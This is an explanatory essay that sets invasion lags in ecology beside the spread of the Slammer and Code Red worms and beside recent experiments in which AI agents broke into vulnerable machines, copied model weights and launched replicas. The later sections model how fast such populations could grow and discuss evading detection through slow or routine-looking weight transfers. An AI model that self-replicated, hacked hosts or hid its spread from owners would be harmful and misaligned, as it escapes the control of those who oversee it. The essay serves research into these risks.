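*The Invasion Ecology of Sleeper Populations* (Spear, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) defines a sleeper population as an introduced population that persists at low abundance for years or decades, often unnoticed, until an environmental factor makes it highly abundant. Unlike a population in an inherent lag, it is not steadily multiplying. It may already be at the carrying capacity of a poor habitat, and then its numbers will rise only if the habitat improves or something limiting the population disappears.

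O'Uhuru explains in *Don't Wake the Sleeper Species!* that Spear and colleagues prefer the term "sleeper populations" to "sleeper species" because the same species may be invasive in one area, permanently harmless in a second and a potential invader in a third. This agrees with the finding that most plants established in several regions had a lag in only some of them.

The spiny water flea, a small crustacean, had both a prolonged lag and a detection lag. Researchers discovered it in Lake Mendota, Wisconsin, in 2009, according to the University of Wisconsin's *UW-Madison research*. It had lived there unnoticed for about 14 years before an unusually cold summer allowed it to multiply. *Outbreak of an undetected invasive species triggered by a climate anomaly* points out that biologists who find a new invader usually know nothing about its earlier numbers. The species may have arrived recently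 and multiplied at once, or been present for years at a density too low to detect.

People can also trigger growth in a sleeper population by altering its habitat. Japanese white-eyes, small introduced songbirds, stayed scarce in Hawaii's Hakalau Forest refuge for at least 20 years from the late 1970s. In 1989, the refuge started restoring native trees on 1,314 hectares of abandoned pasture next to the old forest. *Increase of an introduced bird competitor in old-growth forest associated with restoration* documents a sudden rise in white-eyes in the restored area and links it to the new trees. Kowarik suspected that a warming climate had a similar effect in Europe, because many of the plants with long lags there came from warmer places.

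### Why the shape of the curve does not reveal the cause

Different causes can produce the same acceleration. In the simplest model of a spreading population, the edge of its range advances at a speed of 2√(rD), where r is the growth rate and D measures how far individuals disperse. The speed doubles if a new pollinator quadruples r, or if traffic on a new road carries seeds far enough to quadruple D. A record of the range over time would show the same bend in both cases.

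Coutts, Helmstedt and Bennett (2018), in *Invasion lags*, used a simulation to test how much researchers can learn from such a record. They let a population spread across a fragmented landscape and then ended its lag with a sudden change in dispersal. Even under these controlled conditions, they could hardly predict the lags. They also found a risk of attributing the end of a lag to the wrong mechanism because of the shape of the curve or a coincidence in timing. Several decades in a real landscape will include unusual summers, new roads and changes in farming, so a researcher who looks for a plausible trigger near the end of a lag will often find one.

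The explanations for the cordgrass and the white-eyes depend heavily on timing, so this objection applies to them. It also applies to the climate differences that Robeck and colleagues found. A plant that begins to spread for some other reason will also reach new climates, and the comparison with plants that had no lag only partly addresses this.

Identifying a cause requires evidence from outside the curve, ideally showing how many individuals were present during the lag, what stopped them from multiplying, and whether that obstacle disappeared before growth began. *Historical ecology of a biological invasion* (Albano, Gallmetzer and colleagues, 2017) provides much of this evidence for *Anadara transversa*, a North American clam. In 2000, people found many large specimens at the same time along 200 kilometres of Italy's Adriatic coast. The researchers took sediment cores at two sites off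 the Po delta and dated the layers using radioactive lead and chemical changes in 495 shells of another clam.

The first *Anadara* shells were in layers from the mid-1970s. For more than 20 years, shells were scarce and rarely longer than 5 millimetres, about half the length at which the species breeds. Larvae kept arriving during this time, probably in ships' ballast water, but died before they could reproduce. In the late 1990s, *Anadara* began to grow beyond 10 millimetres, and its numbers rose tenfold. People discovered the species soon after this growth began, long after it had first arrived.

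Albano and colleagues tested whether oxygen shortages had helped *Anadara*, which tolerates water with little oxygen, to establish itself. The shortages became frequent in the early 1970s, but the clam failed to breed for more than two decades afterwards. This failure coincided with a peak in mercury and other metals in the sediment. Two native groups of clams also had few young in those years and partly recovered later, which suggests that the problem was not peculiar to *Anadara*. Bottom water temperature showed no trend that could explain the change. The case for pollution is much stronger than one based on the discovery date alone, but the evidence is still a correlation at two sites. Raising *Anadara* larvae in sediment with and without the metals would test the pollution explanation directly.

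## The Slammer worm of 2003

A computer worm is a program that spreads from one machine to another over a network without anyone's help. Slammer, also called Sapphire, appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, on machines running Microsoft's SQL Server database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that it infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Its growth is easier to reconstruct than a clam's or a maple's because several networks logged its traffic as it spread and researchers could read its code.

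The whole program was 376 bytes long, about four lines of plain text. With the addressing information the internet requires, it was 404 bytes and fit in a single packet. A flaw in SQL Server let this packet start the program on the receiving machine, so the transfer, the break-in and the start of the new instance were practically one event. The new instance then sent the same packet to one random internet address after another.

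The researchers recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour. The true number was higher because mistakes in the worm's random-number generator limited each instance to scanning part of the internet, so some never contacted a network the researchers were monitoring.

### How fast the worm doubled

The usual figure for Slammer's early doubling time, 8.5 seconds, comes from *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, a technical report by the same team (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). They estimated that each instance at first infected about seven hosts per minute, and equated this rate with the 8.5-second doubling time. But a growth rate of 7 per minute gives a doubling time of 0.693/7 minutes, or about 6 seconds. The published figure is close to 60/7 seconds, the average time an instance took to infect one more host.

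That interval is the worm's generation time. If every instance copies itself at a steady rate r from the moment it starts, and none shuts down, the average age of the parents is 1/r. The product of growth rate and generation time is then 1, as in Niel and Lebreton's rule for birds. For the worm, this follows from the assumptions, not from metabolism.

The scanning rate offers a rough check on the growth rate. If each instance sends s packets per second to random addresses, and V of the internet's 2³² addresses belong to vulnerable hosts, then early growth is

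r = s × V / 2³²

Moore and colleagues estimate that each instance of the worm sent about 4,000 packets per second (s). With 75,000 vulnerable hosts, one packet in 57,000 reaches a vulnerable host, so each instance infects 4.2 hosts per minute and the doubling time is 10 seconds. The estimate of seven infections per minute would require about 125,000 vulnerable hosts, which is possible because 75,000 is a minimum. The doubling time was therefore probably between 6 and 10 seconds.

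Slammer spent almost all of its generation time searching for new hosts. At 4,000 packets per second, an instance sent a copy every quarter of a millisecond, but it had to send tens of thousands to reach one vulnerable host.

### Bandwidth-limited and latency-limited spread

An earlier worm, Code Red, also sent itself to random addresses but spread far more slowly. It attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001 and infected more than 359,000 hosts in under 14 hours (Moore, Shannon and claffy, 2002, *Code-Red*). The doubling time usually given for it, 37 minutes, seems to contain the same error as the one given for Slammer. The curve that Moore and colleagues fitted to the outbreak has a growth rate of 1.6 per hour, which gives a doubling time of 26 minutes.

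Code Red had nearly five times as many known victims as Slammer, so its packets should have found targets more often. But it was slower because it had to open a connection to a machine before sending itself, which meant sending a request and waiting for a reply or a timeout. Each instance ran about a hundred such attempts in parallel but managed only 11 new addresses per second, so the average attempt took about nine seconds. A faster internet connection would hardly have helped. Engineers call such a worm latency-limited, where latency is the delay before a reply arrives.

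Slammer needed no reply, so an instance could send packets as fast as its connection allowed. A connection of 100 megabits per second can carry about 31,000 404-byte packets per second, and the fastest instance that Moore and colleagues observed sent 26,000. Instances averaged 4,000 packets per second, or about 13 megabits per second. Slammer was therefore bandwidth-limited, and instances on fast connections reproduced sooner than those on slow ones.

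Neither worm had a juvenile stage, but CodeRedII, an unrelated program released in August 2001, stayed inactive for a day after infecting a machine before it began to spread. If every new instance waits for a time α and then infects others at a rate b, the growth rate r satisfies r = b e^(−rα). With Code Red's rate of 1.6 infections per hour and a wait of one day, r is about 2.7 per day and the doubling time is about six hours, compared with 26 minutes without the wait. Even so, a single instance would have more than 300,000 descendants in under five days if hosts remained plentiful. Moore and colleagues warn against assuming that the delay kept CodeRedII from infecting large numbers of machines.

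### How growth departed from the exponential

A worm that sends itself to random addresses wastes more and more packets as it spreads, because more of the vulnerable hosts are already infected. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) described this with the logistic equation, using infected hosts in place of animals and the total number of vulnerable hosts in place of the carrying capacity.

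Slammer followed this curve at first, then fell below it because it had filled the network's links. Its total output levelled off at just over 55 million packets per second after about three minutes. At the early average of 4,000 packets per second each, about 14,000 instances would have produced that traffic, and 75,000 would have produced 300 million. The later instances must therefore have taken much of their bandwidth from earlier ones. *Coupled Kermack-McKendrick models for randomly scanning and bandwidth-saturating internet worms* adds this bandwidth shortage to a standard epidemic model and reproduces Slammer's total traffic well.

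Once the total output stops rising, additional instances no longer speed up the spread. A constant stream of random packets reaches a fixed proportion of the remaining uninfected hosts each second, so new infections decline steadily. Moore and colleagues calculated that Slammer's peak output would cover over 90% of the internet in just over ten minutes. Coverage would have taken about three minutes if every packet had arrived, but full links and failing routers stopped many.

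The claim that Slammer infected 90% of vulnerable hosts in ten minutes appears to come from this kind of calculation. Nobody counted the infections minute by minute, because the monitors could not detect an infected machine until it sent them a packet. The exact time is therefore uncertain, but the logs make it almost certain that most infections happened within the first few minutes.

### Lags in Slammer and Code Red

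Slammer's inherent lag lasted a minute or two. Growth from one host to a thousand takes ten doublings, which is 60 to 100 seconds at the estimated rates. The worm's early growth matched the model, so there is no sign of a prolonged lag.

The detection lag was also short. Many sites began blocking the worm's packets within an hour, but by then nearly all the vulnerable hosts were infected, so the filters reduced the traffic without limiting the spread. Slammer was conspicuous because it never stopped sending packets. Moore and colleagues thought that if it had stopped after ten minutes, identifying the attack would have taken hours or days, and many infected machines might never have been found.

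Code Red did have a prolonged lag. Its first version appeared on 12 July 2001 and spread slowly for a week because its random-number generator always started from the same value. Every instance therefore tried the same addresses in the same order, so a new one mostly repeated the work of older ones and found few fresh hosts. The number of instances causing new infections hardly rose as more machines were infected, and Staniford and colleagues describe the resulting growth as linear. Exponential growth began on 19 July, when a version with a properly varying start value appeared.

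The evidence for what caused Code Red's slow week comes from the first version's generator. When Moore and colleagues ran it, it produced the same 23 addresses in their monitored network that infected machines had been contacting. A biologist who had only the counts might have blamed a shortage of hosts or an Allee effect. The cause is much more certain than for San Francisco Bay's cordgrass, where hybridization may have ended the lag. Both invasions apparently sped up because the invader changed, but Code Red depended on someone to rewrite its program.

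### Vulnerable hosts and patching

In both outbreaks, the number of vulnerable hosts limited how large the worm's population could grow. Microsoft had released a patch (a correction to the software) the previous summer, so Slammer could infect only machines whose owners had not installed it. According to a commentator quoted by IT World Canada, restarting an infected server removed the worm, as did patching the server or closing the port (the numbered channel) through which the packets came in. A restart alone leaves the flaw in place. During the Code Red outbreak, infected machines were so active that many computers were infected while their owners were installing the patch.

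Patching reduces a worm's final population and also slows its growth. In the logistic equation, the carrying capacity can fall while the growth rate, r, stays the same. But for a worm that searches at random, r is proportional to the number of vulnerable hosts, because that number determines how often its packets reach one. If owners patch half the vulnerable machines, the final population is half as large and the early doubling time is twice as long.

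The Code Red worm was programmed to stop spreading on the 20th of each month, but machines with wrong clocks kept it going until 1 August, when it could spread freely again. Staniford and colleagues found that its growth rate had fallen from 1.8 to 0.7 per hour. Since the program was the same, they concluded that owners had fixed slightly more than half the vulnerable systems in the meantime.

Other evidence suggests a smaller reduction. Moore and colleagues tested random samples of the originally infected machines every day and found only 32% patched before the second outbreak. On its first day, that outbreak reached about 275,000 addresses, 23% fewer than in July. Some of the slowdown may therefore have had causes other than patching, such as providers blocking the worm's traffic. The model in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2002) matched the July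 outbreak more closely than earlier models because it included countermeasures and congested routers as well as the falling number of hosts left to infect. Patching clearly slowed the worm, but the growth rate alone is a poor measure of how many machines had been patched.

The second outbreak also prompted people to patch their machines. The patched share rose from 32% to 64% after 1 August, although the danger had been in the news for days. Patching reduces the supply of vulnerable machines much as overgrazing reduces a herd's food, but plants may grow back, whereas a patched machine stays protected from that worm unless someone undoes the repair.

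### Limits of the comparison with AI

Slammer used up its hosts' network connections, which disrupted cash machines and an emergency call centre and gave owners a strong reason to remove it. But it could run on any ordinary computer with the flawed software and needed very little memory or processing power, so the outbreak doesn't show how a population grows when each instance needs scarce and expensive hardware.

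The worm also had only one way into a machine. When administrators closed the port, its instances kept sending packets that could no longer infect anything there. A program that could look for another flaw might get back into a host after its owner patched the first one, though Slammer's history cannot show how much difference that would make.

An AI agent would have to copy far more data than Slammer did. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, for example, take up about 119 gigabytes, more than 300 million times Slammer's 376 bytes. Transferring them would take about 20 hours at 13 megabits per second, the average rate at which Slammer's instances sent packets. Slammer was also small enough to send its entire program to some 57,000 addresses for every vulnerable host it reached. Doing the same with the weights would require sending nearly 7 million gigabytes per vulnerable host. An AI agent would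 therefore have to find a suitable host before transferring its weights, and would spend time waiting for replies, as Code Red did.

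## Language models copied between GPU servers

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published the experiments by Air and colleagues in May 2026. As far as the group knows, these are the first experiments in which a language model broke into another machine, copied its own weights there and started a working replica. They measured how long a replication takes and how often it succeeds, two of the numbers needed to estimate how fast a population of copied models could grow. They could not measure a third, how soon owners would remove the replicas, because nobody was defending the machines.

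### From separate skills to complete replication

Earlier researchers had tested replication in parts or under easier conditions. Pan and colleagues (2025), whose results Air and colleagues summarize, gave the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B direct access to the target machine, and it replicated in 70% of trials. *RepliBench*, a test suite from the same year, divides replication into 86 tasks in 20 families, which cover obtaining computers and model weights, installing the weights, and persisting on the machines. In 15 of the families, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

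That standard is lenient, since a model that succeeds in 7% of single tries meets it. Complete replication is also harder than any single step because every step must succeed. If five independent steps each succeed 80% of the time, all five succeed in only about a third of runs. *RepliBench* concludes that the five models tested were not yet a credible threat. In self-replication tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, success rates rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. According to Air and colleagues, the institute reported no spontaneous attempts by models. Palisade's agents also acted on instructions, so their results measure their ability to replicate rather than their inclination to do so.

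Most of Palisade's runs used two containers (isolated software environments that behave like separate machines) on one GPU server. One held the agent's files, and the other ran an application that the researchers had deliberately made vulnerable. The researchers gave the agent a single prompt with the target and instructions to break in and install a working copy of the model. The agent then worked alone. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B ran on two H100s, data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the smaller Qwen models needed only one A100, an older GPU. The Claude and GPT models ran on their developers' servers and installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's weights instead of their own.

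Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, produced a replica that answered in 29 of 36 runs, or 81%. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B both reached 33%, and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B reached 19%. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, reached 6%. These rates exclude runs in which a model refused the task. If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4 drops to 15% and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B to 7%. The samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for Qwen3.6-27B runs from roughly 22% to 47%.

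Each rate depends on the harness as well as the model. With the open-weight models, one agent broke in and then started a second to do the copying, so the whole job did not have to fit into one context window (the amount of text a model can consider at once). Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained full control of the target in 30 of 47 runs but started the second agent in only 15. Qwen3.6-27B, which ran in a different harness, gained control in 28 runs and started the second agent in 27. Much of the larger model's shortfall therefore came from the handover between agents, which a better harness might fix. Air and colleagues had not tuned the harness or the prompts for any of the open-weight models.

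The researchers tested whether replicas could reproduce by saving the state of a target after a successful run and using it as the starting point for an attack on a new target. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's success rate fell from 19% on the first hop to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. The agent gained full control of the target in more than 90% of runs on both later hops, compared with 64% on the first, but then failed more often while copying and starting the model.

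The weights were exact copies, so they cannot explain this decline. However, each agent had arranged the files and start-up scripts on its new host in its own way, and the next agent had to work with that setup. Chance may also have contributed, since the three rates are based on only 9, 10 and 6 successes.

### What takes up the generation time

The best measurement of generation time comes from a run on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine with one prompt. The model installed a replica on the American machine. That replica installed another in Finland, which installed a third in India. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total, averaging about 54 minutes each.

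That figure is for a chain of copies in which every hop succeeded. At the main runs' success rate of one in three, only about one chain in 27 would complete three hops without a failure. The run also doesn't measure growth, because each instance made only one replica and the researchers stopped the experiment after the third replica.

The time needed to move the weights is easy to calculate:

transfer time in seconds = 8 × file size in gigabytes / connection speed in gigabits per second

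The factor of 8 converts bytes to bits. At 10 gigabits per second, the 16-minute transfer of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B would take 1.6 minutes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte per parameter, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Moving it would take 2 hours and 13 minutes at 1 gigabit per second and 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second.

A 16-minute transfer would be about a quarter to a half of the 30 to 60 minutes that Air and colleagues give for a whole replication. In most of their runs, though, both containers were on the same server and the weights never crossed the internet, so the transfer probably took a smaller share. The agent spent the rest of the time gaining access and setting up the replica. A connection ten times faster would therefore shorten a 45-minute replication that includes a 16-minute transfer only to 31 minutes.

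Some agents noticed that the model was publicly available on Hugging Face, a website that distributes open-weight models, and downloaded the weights from there instead of sending them from their own host. Nobody had suggested this. An instance that uses this method can set up several replicas at once without splitting its own bandwidth among them. But it depends on a public website, which could block the downloads, and the method works only for models whose weights are public.

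The 30 to 60 minutes exclude the search for a host, which on the open internet could take longer than all the other steps combined. If finding a suitable machine takes a day, a complete attempt takes nearly 25 hours. The tenfold faster connection then shortens it by only 1%, so copying speed would hardly affect the population's growth.

### Growth with failed attempts and lost instances

A simple model shows how success and loss combine. Suppose that every instance makes one attempt in each period, with a chance p of producing a replica. At the end of the period, each instance, old or new, has a chance d of disappearing because an owner finds it, restarts the machine or cuts its connection. One instance becomes 1 + p instances on average, and a share 1 − d of them remains. The population therefore multiplies in each period by

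(1 + p)(1 − d)

It shrinks when this product is below 1, which happens when d is greater than p/(1 + p). For p = 0.81, the limit is 0.81/1.81, or about 45%. The table gives the limits for the other success rates, along with the doubling times for 45-minute attempts, the middle of Air and colleagues' range.

| Agent | Success per attempt | Loss per attempt above which the population shrinks | Doubling time without losses | Doubling time with 10% losses |
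|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (installing Qwen) | 81% | 45% | 0.9 hours | 1.1 hours |
| GPT-5.4 (installing Qwen), Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 25% | 1.8 hours | 2.9 hours |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 19% | 16% | 3.0 hours | 7.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4 (installing Qwen) | 6% | 6% | 8.9 hours | population shrinks |

Losses lengthen the doubling time most for agents that seldom succeed. A 10% loss lengthens it by about a fifth at a success rate of 81% and more than doubles it at 19%.

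The population shrinks if its half-life, the time in which owners remove half of the instances, is shorter than its doubling time without losses. To stop agents with a 33% success rate and 45-minute attempts, owners would have to remove half of all instances every 1.8 hours, including those created in the meantime.

Organizations rarely react that fast. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. With a half-life of ten days, only about 0.2% of instances would disappear during a 45-minute attempt, too few to stop even the agents with a success rate of 6%. But slower attempts would give owners more time. At a success rate of 33%, doubling takes 2.4 attempts, so a ten-day half-life would stop growth if each attempt, including the search for a host, took more than about four days. The difficulty of finding hosts therefore affects both whether the population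 grows and how fast.

Small populations can also die out by chance even when their expected size is growing. With a success rate of one in three and a 10% loss, the expected number of instances rises by 20% per attempt, but a single founder's line still has a 26% chance of dying out. With a 20% loss, the risk is 69%. Ten founders would reduce that 69% to about 2% if their fates were independent. But copies that run the same software may not be independent, because a defender who learns to recognize one can look for the rest.

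The model treats p, the chance of success, as constant, but it will probably soon fall because agents will break into the easiest machines first, leaving the better-protected ones. The number of usable hosts also sets a carrying capacity. If 1,000 suitable machines existed, a population that doubled every 53 minutes would occupy them all in about nine hours, assuming it could find each one without searching.

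### The simulator's 13,000 replicas

Palisade also published a simulator that extrapolates from its measurements. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Opus produced 13,000 replicas within twelve hours in the simulation. That takes 13.7 doublings, or one about every 53 minutes. The growth model gives almost the same result if each attempt takes 45 minutes, 81% of attempts succeed and no replicas are lost. Twelve hours allow 16 rounds of attempts, and 1.81¹⁶ is about 13,300.

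The result depends heavily on those assumptions. The population after twelve hours would be about 2,500 with a 10% loss per attempt and about 130 with a 25% loss. A success rate of 33% without losses would give about 100. The Decoder notes that the simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets and that the researchers call the figure an upper limit.

Another problem is that Opus was installing Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, so the replicas have Qwen's success rate of 19% and only the original agent has Opus's 81%. If Opus keeps adding Qwen replicas at its own rate and they reproduce at theirs, the growth model gives about 65 replicas after twelve hours. This may still be too high, because Qwen's success rate was lower on later hops.

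For the population to keep growing at Opus's rate, every new host would have to query Opus on Anthropic's servers. The agents would then be copying their harness but not the model that directs it. Anthropic could stop them all by blocking their accounts, but blocking accounts would not stop a replica that runs its own weights.

In Palisade's experiments, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B used two H100 GPUs, so 13,000 replicas would occupy 26,000 of them. Companies own far more than that, but the agents could only use machines they could reach and break into that also had enough free memory. The simulator does not model the search for such machines.

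### A slower worm in Toronto

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype worm from the University of Toronto that had to do more of the searching itself. The researchers tested it on a closed network of 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and small connected devices. Every machine had at least one deliberate weakness, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. The worm used an open-weight model that fits on one GPU. In 15 seven-day runs, it installed itself on an average of 20.4 machines, and its longest lines of descent averaged 5.1 generations, with a maximum of seven.

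The worm took about five days to reach half the network. If its growth had been exponential, its doubling time would have been about 30 hours, more than 30 times as long as in Palisade's simulator. The longest lines averaged 5.1 generations in a week, or up to 33 hours per generation, compared with 54 minutes in Palisade's chain.

Guan and colleagues attribute the worm's slow pace to the hundreds of model queries it needed for each target. Palisade's agents had a known target, and each application had one simple flaw. The Toronto worm had to examine many different machines, and only 44% of its attempts to take control succeeded. Its replicas kept retrying the difficult machines, so a failed attempt delayed the worm but did not necessarily protect the machine.

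Once the worm controlled a machine, it installed a working agent there 88% of the time. The researchers had given it ready-made installation tools because it had often made mistakes without them. In most cases, these tools only had to set up the harness, so the rate is not comparable with Palisade's. But the improvement supports the view that many set-up failures come from the harness and that better software could prevent them.

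Most of the worm's copies consisted only of its harness, because 28 of the 33 machines had no GPU. These copies sent their queries to a model running elsewhere, which lets a worm use far more machines than could run the model. Such a worm has two carrying capacities, the number of machines that can run the harness and the much smaller number that can run the model. If owners remove the few model instances, the harnesses have no model to direct them.

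In the main runs, the number of model instances did not grow. To run several networks in parallel, the researchers used a shared pool of GPUs to answer all the worm's questions, even after it had captured a machine that counted as having its own GPUs. They tested complete copies separately, with real GPUs attached, and the worm got the model and the agent running in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). Guan and colleagues warn that a worm might spread more slowly if it starts with a single GPU and has to wait for its answers.

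The average number of infected machines rose linearly at first and then levelled off. If each agent had reproduced at a constant rate, the number should have grown exponentially while hosts were plentiful. Growth may have been linear because the agents shared GPUs. If the GPUs were fully occupied, doubling the number of agents would have halved the speed at which each received answers, leaving total output unchanged. Slammer's total output likewise stopped rising once it had filled the network's links.

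The shape of the curve may also have more ordinary causes. With 33 machines, the population could double only about five times, and several replicas may have spent time on the same target. Averaging 15 runs that sped up at different times would also smooth out an exponential start. The experiment shows that an AI worm can spread for several generations, but it gives little evidence of how a large population would grow.

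### Conspicuous transfers and weak targets

The main objection to Palisade's results is that a real network would be harder to enter and easier to monitor. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* cites Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, who compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and told The Guardian that even a medium level of monitoring might make the outcome far less alarming. He also said that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new host would attract attention.

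In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence says that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos currently needs too many resources to replicate itself. Hintze expects the covert spread of a current large model to be easy to detect, although better hardware and algorithms may change this.

Air and colleagues reply that large transfers and busy GPU servers are routine wherever people work with AI models. Their agents also moved the weights in several ways and set up each host differently, so a defender could not rely on one fixed pattern. The reply is partly convincing, because the machines that can run a large model are often in places where such files move every day. O'Reilly's objection applies better to an ordinary office network with a few GPUs.

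Even in a data centre, a replica has to use the GPUs to do anything. Someone who pays $5 to $8 an hour to rent two H100s has good reason to notice when they are busy with somebody else's work. The ten-day median for detecting intrusions may therefore overestimate how long a replica would go unnoticed.

An agent could make the transfer less conspicuous by sending the weights slowly, but this would slow its growth. Sending 119 gigabytes over a whole day requires only 11 megabits per second. The generation time would then be more than a day, and owners would have longer to find each instance before it reproduced. A smaller model avoids part of this trade-off because it has less data to send, although Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, expect a doubling time of days for a small model that spreads over cheap devices.

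Palisade's researchers acknowledge that their targets were weak. Each had a single, simple flaw, lacked the protective layers common on real systems, and contained login details that real applications rarely expose. The researchers also note that only a small fraction of servers on the internet have suitable GPUs. Because of these limits, the measured success rates are probably much too high for well-protected machines. The limits matter less for the steps after the break-in, where many of the open-weight models' runs failed.

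### Possible lags

An inherent lag would be short if the population grew as fast as the simulator assumes. The population would reach about 114 instances after six hours and add nearly 12,900 in the next six. Somebody who noticed it only when it reached 1,000 would notice it about nine hours after growth began. If finding a host took a day, the same growth would take about twelve days.

No experiment has yet followed a population long enough to show a prolonged lag, but one could occur under the growth model. If agents succeeded in 6% of attempts and lost 5% of their instances in each 45-minute period, the population would take about three days to double. If the success rate then rose to 33%, the doubling time would fall to just over two hours. Someone who saw only the population counts might think that more hosts had become available or that defenders had stopped paying attention.

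The improvement would have to come from a better model or harness. Hintze explains that a model that copies its weight file exactly cannot evolve, because its offspring are identical to it. A population of such copies therefore could not evolve out of a lag the way smooth cordgrass may have by hybridizing. But an agent can install a different model's weights on the next host, as Opus did with Qwen's. If a better open-weight model appeared, an existing population could switch to it within one generation.

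## A small model spread over Android TV boxes

In a study of 12 October 2026, William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, asked whether a small model could spread over cheap television boxes without using a data centre. Few people check what is running on these boxes, whereas anyone who rents out H100s has a reason to check them. Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to be slow, with "a doubling time of days", as quoted in NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*

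### Three partial tests of replication

Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* lists the study's five steps of replication. The model finds a target, gains the right to run programs there, transfers its weights and supporting software, starts inference on the new device, and repeats the process from there. Each experiment covered only some of these steps.

The first experiment tested whether cheap devices could run a fairly capable model. Zhou and Freeman split Gemma4-26B-A4B, an open-weight Google model with 26 billion parameters, across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. According to *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* (Tom's Hardware), the boxes generated 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At that speed, a twelve-token sentence took about half a minute.

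In the second experiment, the smaller Qwen3.5-9B had to get inference running on nine types of hardware, and it succeeded on eight. They included small Jetson Nano boards, Macs, a desktop with a gaming graphics card, and data-centre chips from Google and AMD. Slammer could run only on machines with one company's database software. The test shows that a small model can adapt to many kinds of host, but most of this hardware is far more powerful than a TV box.

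The third experiment came closest to complete replication. It used eight emulated Android devices on Google's cloud servers. GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model, set up inference on all eight in four of five trials and on seven in the fifth. However, the researchers had configured the devices to accept connections without authentication, so the agent did not have to break in.

GLM-5.2 also never ran on the devices. It has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server and installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on each device. GLM-5.2 therefore did not copy itself across the machines, although NDTV writes that it did. Llama 3.1 8B probably could not have continued the spread, in which case switching off GLM-5.2's server would have ended it.

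No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. The others could query a larger model for help but made no meaningful use of this option. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, adds that models stronger than GLM-5.2 also completed the simplified sequence. Models under 30 billion parameters could carry out the individual steps but struggled to complete all of them in order.

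The missing access barrier is somewhat realistic. According to Centrum.cz, some real TV boxes left the factory with the same weakness, and criminals exploited it to build Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices under remote control). Using a separate server is a more serious limitation, because it leaves open whether any model small enough for the boxes could spread by itself.

### Inference speed and generation time

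Replication between GPU servers took under an hour with the hosts supplied. On TV boxes it would take days, mainly because the model generates text so slowly. If an agent needs W tokens to make a replica and generates v tokens per second, the generation time T cannot be shorter than

T = W / v

At 0.39 tokens per second, an instance produces about 34,000 tokens a day, so a task of 100,000 tokens takes three days.

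Zhou and Freeman estimated the set-up time from how many tokens the models used in the hardware tests and how fast the boxes ran. Setting up inference would take 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for Gemma. At 0.39 tokens per second, Gemma's range corresponds to roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens. If every attempt succeeded and every other step took no time, a population of Gemma instances would double every three to six days. Searching for devices, gaining access and recovering from failures would lengthen the doubling time.

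Transferring the weights would add only 2% to the shortest set-up time. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, Gemma's weights take up 13 gigabytes, which a home connection could send in about an hour and a half at 20 megabits per second.

The tokens needed to make a replica (W) correspond to the energy needed to build a young deer, and the parent's inference speed (v) corresponds to the mother's metabolic rate. But no rule like quarter-power scaling links W and v in models. Faster hardware raises v without changing the task, and better software can reduce W on the same hardware.

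The second possibility weakens the prediction of slow growth. An ordinary program can install files without generating any tokens, and Tom's Hardware describes a hybrid in which conventional code handles the routine steps and the model handles only unexpected problems. If a script replaced nine-tenths of the tokens, Gemma's 71 hours would shrink to about seven. The doubling time of days applies to a replicator that must reason through each set-up. Conventional malware takes only seconds on a device that matches its author's assumptions, but it usually fails on others.

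### Groups of fifteen devices

A single TV box cannot hold Gemma. Centrum.cz reports that the boxes have 1 to 4 gigabytes of memory each and that the model had to be split across all 15. A smaller group might work with different boxes or stronger compression. The weights take up 13 gigabytes, so they would fit in the memory of four 4-gigabyte boxes if nothing else needed the space. GLM-5.2 takes up over a terabyte and would need more than 250 4-gigabyte boxes.

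A group smaller than the minimum, whatever that is exactly, cannot run the model, so it makes no replicas. This resembles the threshold in a strong Allee effect, below which a population of animals or plants shrinks. The comparison is an inference because the experiment did not measure growth at different group sizes, and it holds only if each device counts as an individual. Once 15 boxes form a working instance, that instance needs no others to reproduce. An incomplete group also does not necessarily shrink, since 14 boxes can stay captured until a fifteenth is added, provided that an instance elsewhere is still looking for one.

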